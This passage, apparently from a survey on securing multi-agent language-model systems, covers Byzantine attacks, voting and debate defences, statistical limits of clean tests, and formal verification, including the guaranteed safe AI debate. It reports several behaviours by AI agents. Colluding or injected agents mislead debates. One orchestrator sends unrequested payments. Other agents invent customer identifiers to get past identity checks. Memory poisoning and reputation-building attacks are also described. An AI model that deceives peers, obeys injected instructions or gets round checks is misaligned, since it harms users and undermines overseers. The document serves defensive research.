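
The last row also shows that communicating can make agents less accurate. All four GPT-5.6 agents solved every problem before exchanging any messages, so even under SAC they would have done better alone. Weaker agents can become more accurate by communicating. In one test with small open language models on a complete network, accuracy rose from 42% to 55%.

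These attackers were easy to detect by reading their answers, because they sent a weaker language model's response to an unrelated question and relied on the false confidence score to spread it. Lee and colleagues list the use of a single attack as a limitation. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) later found in *Persuasion from Within* that one trained malicious agent among four could defeat defences that had withstood scripted attackers, reducing accuracy under SAC from 68.3% to 36.8%.

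*MiniRep* (2026) weights agents' answers by their past performance. Its threat model includes a malicious agent that behaves honestly until it has a good reputation and then attacks at a moment of its choice. A test in which agents misbehave from the first question would miss this attack.

### Choosing an answer without a leader

In some systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A malicious leader can waste a round each time its turn comes, and voters may accept a mediocre proposal when another agent has a better answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system without a leader. Worker agents answer the question independently, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.

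Each evaluation is thus a vector of five numbers. If *A₁*, …, *Aₙ* are the evaluators' vectors for one answer, the software combines them into their geometric median, the point *z* that minimises

‖*z* − *A₁*‖ + … + ‖*z* − *Aₙ*‖

The answer with the highest combined score wins. An extreme vector moves the geometric median much less than it moves the mean.

DecentLLMs chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a system that needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a simple majority, but they didn't run either vote. They assumed that the leader proposes an answer about a third or half of the way down the ranking (the fourth- or fifth-best of nine workers' answers), since such an answer could attract enough votes. A leader that happened to propose a higher-ranked answer would do better.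 The advantage in speed has a clearer cause, because DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were malicious, whereas the simulated leader-based systems needed more time for each consecutive malicious leader.

Jo and Park tested resistance to malicious evaluators on a single question. Eight evaluators were honest, and the malicious ones gave full marks to a malicious worker's answer and zero to all others. A correct answer won with up to six malicious evaluators, but the malicious answer won with seven, even though they were still a minority of the fifteen evaluators.

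A minority of malicious evaluators can control an answer's score if the honest evaluators disagree enough about it. Seven identical malicious vectors hold the geometric median at their own position unless the honest evaluators pull it away with a combined strength of more than 7. Each honest evaluator pulls with strength 1 towards its own vector. Eight pulls in the same direction have a combined strength of 8, but pulls in different directions partly cancel out. Jo and Park also warn that wide variation in honest scores makes the method vulnerable.

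A robust median can't correct mistakes that honest evaluators share. In the same example, with one malicious evaluator, the winning answer scored 88.2 and an incorrect answer from an honest worker scored 83.0. The malicious worker's answer scored 28.5, but it was easy to reject because Jo and Park simulated malicious workers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random.

### Colluding debaters and newer language models

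*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents instructed to mislead. Five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own once. An orchestrator, the agent that runs the debate, then writes the final answer. The researchers made three of the five agents malicious and counted how often this turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. With GPT-4o, this happened on 28.3% of questions when the malicious agents all supported the same wrong answer, 11.3% when each chose its own, and 5.7% when they sent different answers to different agents.

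Sending different messages to different agents was the least effective way to change the answer, although this tactic is what makes Byzantine agents so hard to resist in the classical problem. It split the attackers' support, and the orchestrator could compare all the final answers and the evidence for them. The same attack produced the highest rate of unauthorised file access or changes, 74% compared with 49% for colluding attackers. However, that measure includes any unauthorised access or changes that would have happened without an attack. In one example, the orchestrator saved its answer to a file that nobody had asked for.

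Newer language models resisted collusion better. The share of correct answers that turned wrong fell to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. But when Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator instead of the debaters, using GPT-4o, the attack succeeded every time. The orchestrator can overrule the debate, so making the debate robust does little to stop this attack.

At most 3.26% of honest debaters who started with a correct answer switched to a wrong one, which suggests that much of the damage occurred when the orchestrator combined the answers. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports that adding an honest agent from a different model family reduced how often honest agents abandoned correct answers.

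Discussion can also spread a harmful instruction. In another test by Liu and colleagues, a user asked only for an address update, but an injected instruction led the agents to a bill that requested payment. An agent working alone read the bill but updated only the address. In a group of five, two agents initially recommended paying. After one round of debate all five recommended it, and the orchestrator sent the money.

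### How much a clean test shows

A successful attack disproves the claim that the tested system is resistant. A single agent with a false confidence score showed that the method of Zheng and colleagues does not withstand agents that can lie in any way, regardless of its results with six weaker agents. Surviving a test is much weaker evidence of resistance, even if the real attacker behaves exactly like the simulated one.

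Suppose a system fails in 1% of runs. The probability that 300 independent runs include no failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean test of that length is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean a hundred failures a day in a system that handles 10,000 tasks daily. In general, the highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of runs. This is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*:

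| Independent runs without a failure | Failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With this method, showing that failures occur less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure. Most of the experiments above used 10 to 100 runs or questions per setting. Failure rates based on only a few failures are also imprecise. GPT-6 Astra's 3.3% rate comes from two failures in 61 questions, and a system with a true failure rate of 10% would have two or fewer failures about 5% of the time.

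The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and typical of later use. Gao ran each language model 40 times per setting, but these runs were five repeats of the same eight problems. Zheng and colleagues chose their ten arithmetic problems because strong language models tend to solve them and weak ones don't, so the results may not apply to other problems.

The failure rate in the table also applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test, and a real attacker can choose a different one. Even a million runs without a failure against attackers who push towards 0 or 50 would not bound the failure rate against an attacker who stays within the honest range.

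## From a verified formal model to a safe system

A proof about a formal model does not show by itself that a real system is safe. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The threat model covers the real attackers.
2. The formal model keeps every detail on which harm depends.
3. The running system behaves as the formal model says.
4. Attacks and faults compromise no more components than the proof allows.
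5. The verified property is what safety requires.

If any of these five premises is false, the proof is still mathematically correct and the system may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a good reason to believe the system is safe. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, can be only 59% sure that all five are true.

### Attackers outside the threat model

A modeller can make the threat model more realistic by assuming very little about the attacker. A proof against Byzantine agents, for example, covers even tactics that nobody has thought of. But it covers only the components that the modeller lets the attacker control. If seven agents vote and up to two may be Byzantine, the proof still relies on the software that counts the votes, the tools that all seven consult and the service that installs their updates.

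Surveys of known attacks can help a modeller find such gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers. Chu sorts attacks into seven layers, such as an agent's memory, its tools and its coordination with other agents, and into four classes by how quickly they take effect. Chu found no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations, though three of those seven include documented attacks. One person did the sorting, so the counts are approximate, but the grid could still serve as a checklist. For example, a malicious document might corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its decisions weeks later. A proof about malicious agents covers this only if the modeller counts that agent as compromised.

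The modeller has to trust some components, because no useful property would hold if the attacker controlled everything. The modeller must justify that trust, for example with an independent security review. The threat model should also include attackers who break no rules, such as those who follow the whole A2A specification.

### Details outside the formal model

Every formal model leaves something out, and that matters if harm depends on what is missing. In the studies of AI modules, the quality variable can rise when a module accepts a worthless learned model. Similarly, a theorem about average error doesn't rule out a backdoor.

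However, a formal model can be useful without being precise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that the model must be sound, meaning that everything it implies about the real system is true, but need not be complete. For instance, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50, without predicting the exact value. Modellers can make a model sound by allowing every outcome that might occur, as a may-abstraction does. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation.

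For example, suppose a modeller of the ring of AI modules adds a variable for real quality, from 0 to 2, but doesn't know how merging affects it. The sound choice is to let every merge produce any value in that range. No proof then depends on a false rule about merging, but the checker can't prove that quality stays high, because in the model a merge between two honest modules of quality 2 can produce 0.

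A stronger result requires a stronger assumption, such as that merging two honest learned models never lowers a module's quality by more than one point. A module that starts with quality 2 would then have at least 1 after one merge, but it could fall to 0 after two unless it trains successfully in between. The modeller would also need evidence for the assumption, probably from tests.

Ammann suggests monitoring the system for behaviour that its formal model doesn't allow, and switching to a more cautious mode if any occurs. In the ring, a module could stop merging if its measured quality fell by two points at once. This helps only if the monitor measures something that reveals the problem in time.

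### Bugs in verified systems

Even an accurate formal model of a design guarantees nothing if the software does something else. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such failures in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The developers of these three research systems had produced machine-checked proofs about the code itself, not just the design. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found 16 bugs:

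| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between the verified code and the network, disk or other software | 11 | Verdi erased its saved data before it had safely written the replacement, so a crash at that moment lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving software crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
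| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 interface bugs could crash or hang a server. In one of them, code generated from a verified program ran out of memory on one server when another fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not rule this out because it did not cover memory use.

Two of the tool bugs made each other worse. The proving software in the IronFleet package crashed because it came with incompatible libraries, and the build tool then accepted any program without warning the developer, even one containing an obviously false statement.

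The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for verification, since such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. Verification could still plausibly explain the difference, because a verified component can violate its specification only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or tools hides it.

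IronFleet and Verdi were designed to withstand crashes but not false messages, so the results are weaker evidence about software that faces an attacker. An attacker could easily exploit one of the bugs in Verdi, which let a client hide extra commands inside a single request.

The interfaces usually had only a few hundred lines of code, so developers can test them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it might detect a smaller share of new ones. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, describes similar problems in implementations of Raft, a consensus protocol with a formal specification. Antithesis, which sells software testing, credits the specification with preventing many errors but warns that code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

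Part of this premise is easier to defend for language-model agents if the formal model already allows the language model every permitted choice. Developers then have to check only the surrounding software, for example by replaying counterexamples on it.

### Shared flaws and spreading attacks

Seven agents can reach Byzantine agreement if at most two are compromised. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The probability that three or more are compromised is

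1 − 0.95⁷ − 7(0.05)(0.95)⁶ − 21(0.05)²(0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.4%

If all seven agents run the same language model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can compromise all of them at once. If the 5% is the chance of this happening, the probability of exceeding the limit is also 5%, about 13 times as high as if the agents were compromised independently.

Even a small risk of a shared flaw can account for most of the chance of failure. Suppose each agent's total risk is still 5%, including a 0.5% chance that a shared flaw compromises the whole group. The probability that three or more are compromised rises to about 0.8%. Adding agents doesn't remove the shared risk. A group of 13 can tolerate four compromised members, and the probability of exceeding that limit is about 0.03% if failures are independent, but the shared flaw keeps it above 0.5%.

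*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the same independence assumption explicit in a simpler case. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n* and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². Two independent filters that each miss one attack in a thousand would both miss only one in a million. But an attacker can search for an input that defeats both, so a low rate of joint failure on random inputs does not establish independence.

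Running the agents on different language models can help. To keep a flaw in one language model from compromising more than two of seven agents, the designers need at least four language models, with no more than two agents on each. The agents may still share other software. For instance, if they all use the MCP kit that passes injected text through unchanged, they all have that weakness even if their language models differ.

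An attack can also spread once the system is running. Chu warns that a compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents to take over a whole network from a single point of entry. Chu lists this among three "production incidents" but describes a possibility rather than a particular case. The payment test by Liu and colleagues gives some experimental evidence of such spread.

Suppose each of the seven agents has an independent 5% chance of being compromised at the start. Each compromised agent then sends one malicious message to every honest agent, and each message has an independent 20% chance of compromising its receiver. If exactly one agent is compromised at first, this single round has a 34% chance of compromising at least two more. Across all possible starting numbers, the probability that three or more agents end up compromised is about 13%, compared with 0.4% without spread.

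Designers can slow an attack by limiting which agents communicate and by restarting or repairing agents regularly. But a restart doesn't help if the agent reloads a corrupted memory. Chu cites an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so there is little evidence about how well these defences work.

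### Agreement on a harmful action

A system can satisfy every verified property and still cause serious harm. Suppose seven agents manage a company's backups and use a verified consensus protocol to decide whether to delete a file. The file is the only copy of the company's accounts, but a faulty tool reports to all seven agents that it is a duplicate, so every honest agent proposes deleting it.

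Besides agreement and termination, many consensus protocols guarantee that if all the honest agents propose the same action, they choose it. In this example, the protocol therefore requires them to delete the file. It would ensure the deletion even if two of the agents were compromised.

Preventing this harm requires a property about the file, such as "the system never deletes the last copy". The formal model would need to record both how many copies exist and how many the tool reports, and the agents would need a way to check the tool.

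Blocking forbidden actions may not be enough either. Dantas and colleagues discuss a 2026 study in which Sah, Srivastava and colleagues examined customer-service agents that used two open-weight language models. The software blocked up to 94% of the agents' forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check, and kept trying new ones when the software blocked them.

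Many of these failures may have been unfinished tasks rather than harm. The result may also not apply to stronger language models or other forms of enforcement, since Agent-C slightly increased the number of tasks its agents completed within the rules. But it shows that a system can have a high rate of blocked actions and still hardly work.

Translating what people want into a formula is also difficult. On a test called Planetarium, GPT-4o wrote planning problems in a formal language. Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning, and that the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. In a different test, on temporal formulas, asking users to clarify ambiguous requirements raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer language models may do much better, but valid syntax still doesn't show that a formula means what its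 user intended.

Developers can test a specification by deliberately breaking the system and checking whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet's code to disable its protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one operation could leave the counter at any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to exclude duplicates, but anyone who had relied on it to do so would still have been wrong.

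A modeller could have used the same approach to expose the likely problem with φ₂ in the study of AI modules, by replacing the impersonator with a harmless one that still reports a quality of 0.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose including more of these premises in the proof. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result can be a proof for every input or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

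Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, especially when an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but it leaves out attackers who search for a system's weakest point.

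Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend their time identifying threats directly. Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so others can examine them. Critics also object that nobody could collect complete data about the initial state of the world. Ammann answers that a sound formal model can leave many values unspecified and still be used to prove that a particular limit is never exceeded.

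The disagreement is partly about scope. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann also excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. One reader, who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper, commented that supporters justify the approach by citing the dangers of advanced AI in general, but use examples from closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible. This objection applies especially to language-model agents, since they communicate in natural language. It applies less to proofs about the surrounding software, because that software can limit an agent's payments without interpreting its messages.

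The guarantee depends on the world model, so it makes sense to monitor whether that model is still accurate, although the same reader argued that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Ammann describes a design in which a powerful but untrusted controller may act only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety. The verifier then needs to check only about two steps ahead, which is much easier than verifying a whole plan. The design suits machines that can slow down or stop, but it wouldn't help after an agent had sent money that nobody could recover.

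Verification can also limit a malicious component's influence on the result. If a verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one, the component must either supply that answer or withhold it. However, most tasks for AI agents, including training a model, have more than one acceptable answer.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but concludes that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Later that year, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder, stopped choosing a team for one research area of the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple had launched. It also widened the programme's verification toolkit from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware (ARIA,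 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work.

Software is a promising target for verification because its rules are much easier to state exactly than those of society or biology. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, developers could verify more of the interfaces where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs. People would still have to decide which attackers to include and what counts as harm.

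For language-model agents, the evidence so far supports the critics of broad guarantees. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no method that was reliable, complete and scalable and also captured the intended meaning and kept the agent useful. The verified systems handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions. Both studies on multi-agent verification combined the agents into a single machine and did not examine what groups of agents could enforce.

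Narrower checks have been more successful. In one reviewed study, an automatic check of 18 agent workflows found structural defects in 27% and violations of a human-approval policy in 55%. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low, usually because each depends on one or two studies. One person did most of the screening for their review, and a later check found 11 relevant studies that the screening had missed.

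### Reporting a verification result

Readers can judge a verification result only if they know what it assumes. A sound report should include at least the following:

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Which components they may control, how many, what they can see and do, and whether an attack can spread |
| Formal model | Its rules and initial states, what it omits, and why those omissions don't affect the result |
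| Property | The exact formula, the value of every constant, and when each condition in it is true |
| Verdict | Whether the check was exact, which system sizes it covered, and which checks failed or ran out of time |
| Software | Which version the result applies to, how the developers compared it with the formal model, and which parts nobody verified |
| Limit on compromised components | The evidence for it, including which language models, tools and suppliers the components share |
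| Tests of the property | Whether it still holds without an attacker, and whether it fails when someone deliberately breaks the system |

These details are not mere formalities, as the undefined *k* and *shared* in the 2023 study of AI modules show.

If a report also includes experiments, Dantas and colleagues recommend releasing the code, fixing the versions and settings of the language models, and repeating the runs to calculate confidence intervals. They recommend reporting how many tasks the agents complete both correctly and safely, as well as how many forbidden actions the software blocks. Developers should also measure the delay that enforcement causes. Only one of the six enforcement systems Dantas and colleagues compared had a reported delay in milliseconds.

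A report on a group of payment agents might summarise its main result like this: "If at most two of the seven agents are Byzantine, no two honest agents ever approve different payments. This holds in every run of the published formal model, which assumes that every message arrives within one second. We tested the voting software against the formal model but did not verify the bank's software. No more than two agents use the same language model, but all seven use the same communication kit, so a flaw in that kit could invalidate the result. We did not check whether the customer wants the approved payments."
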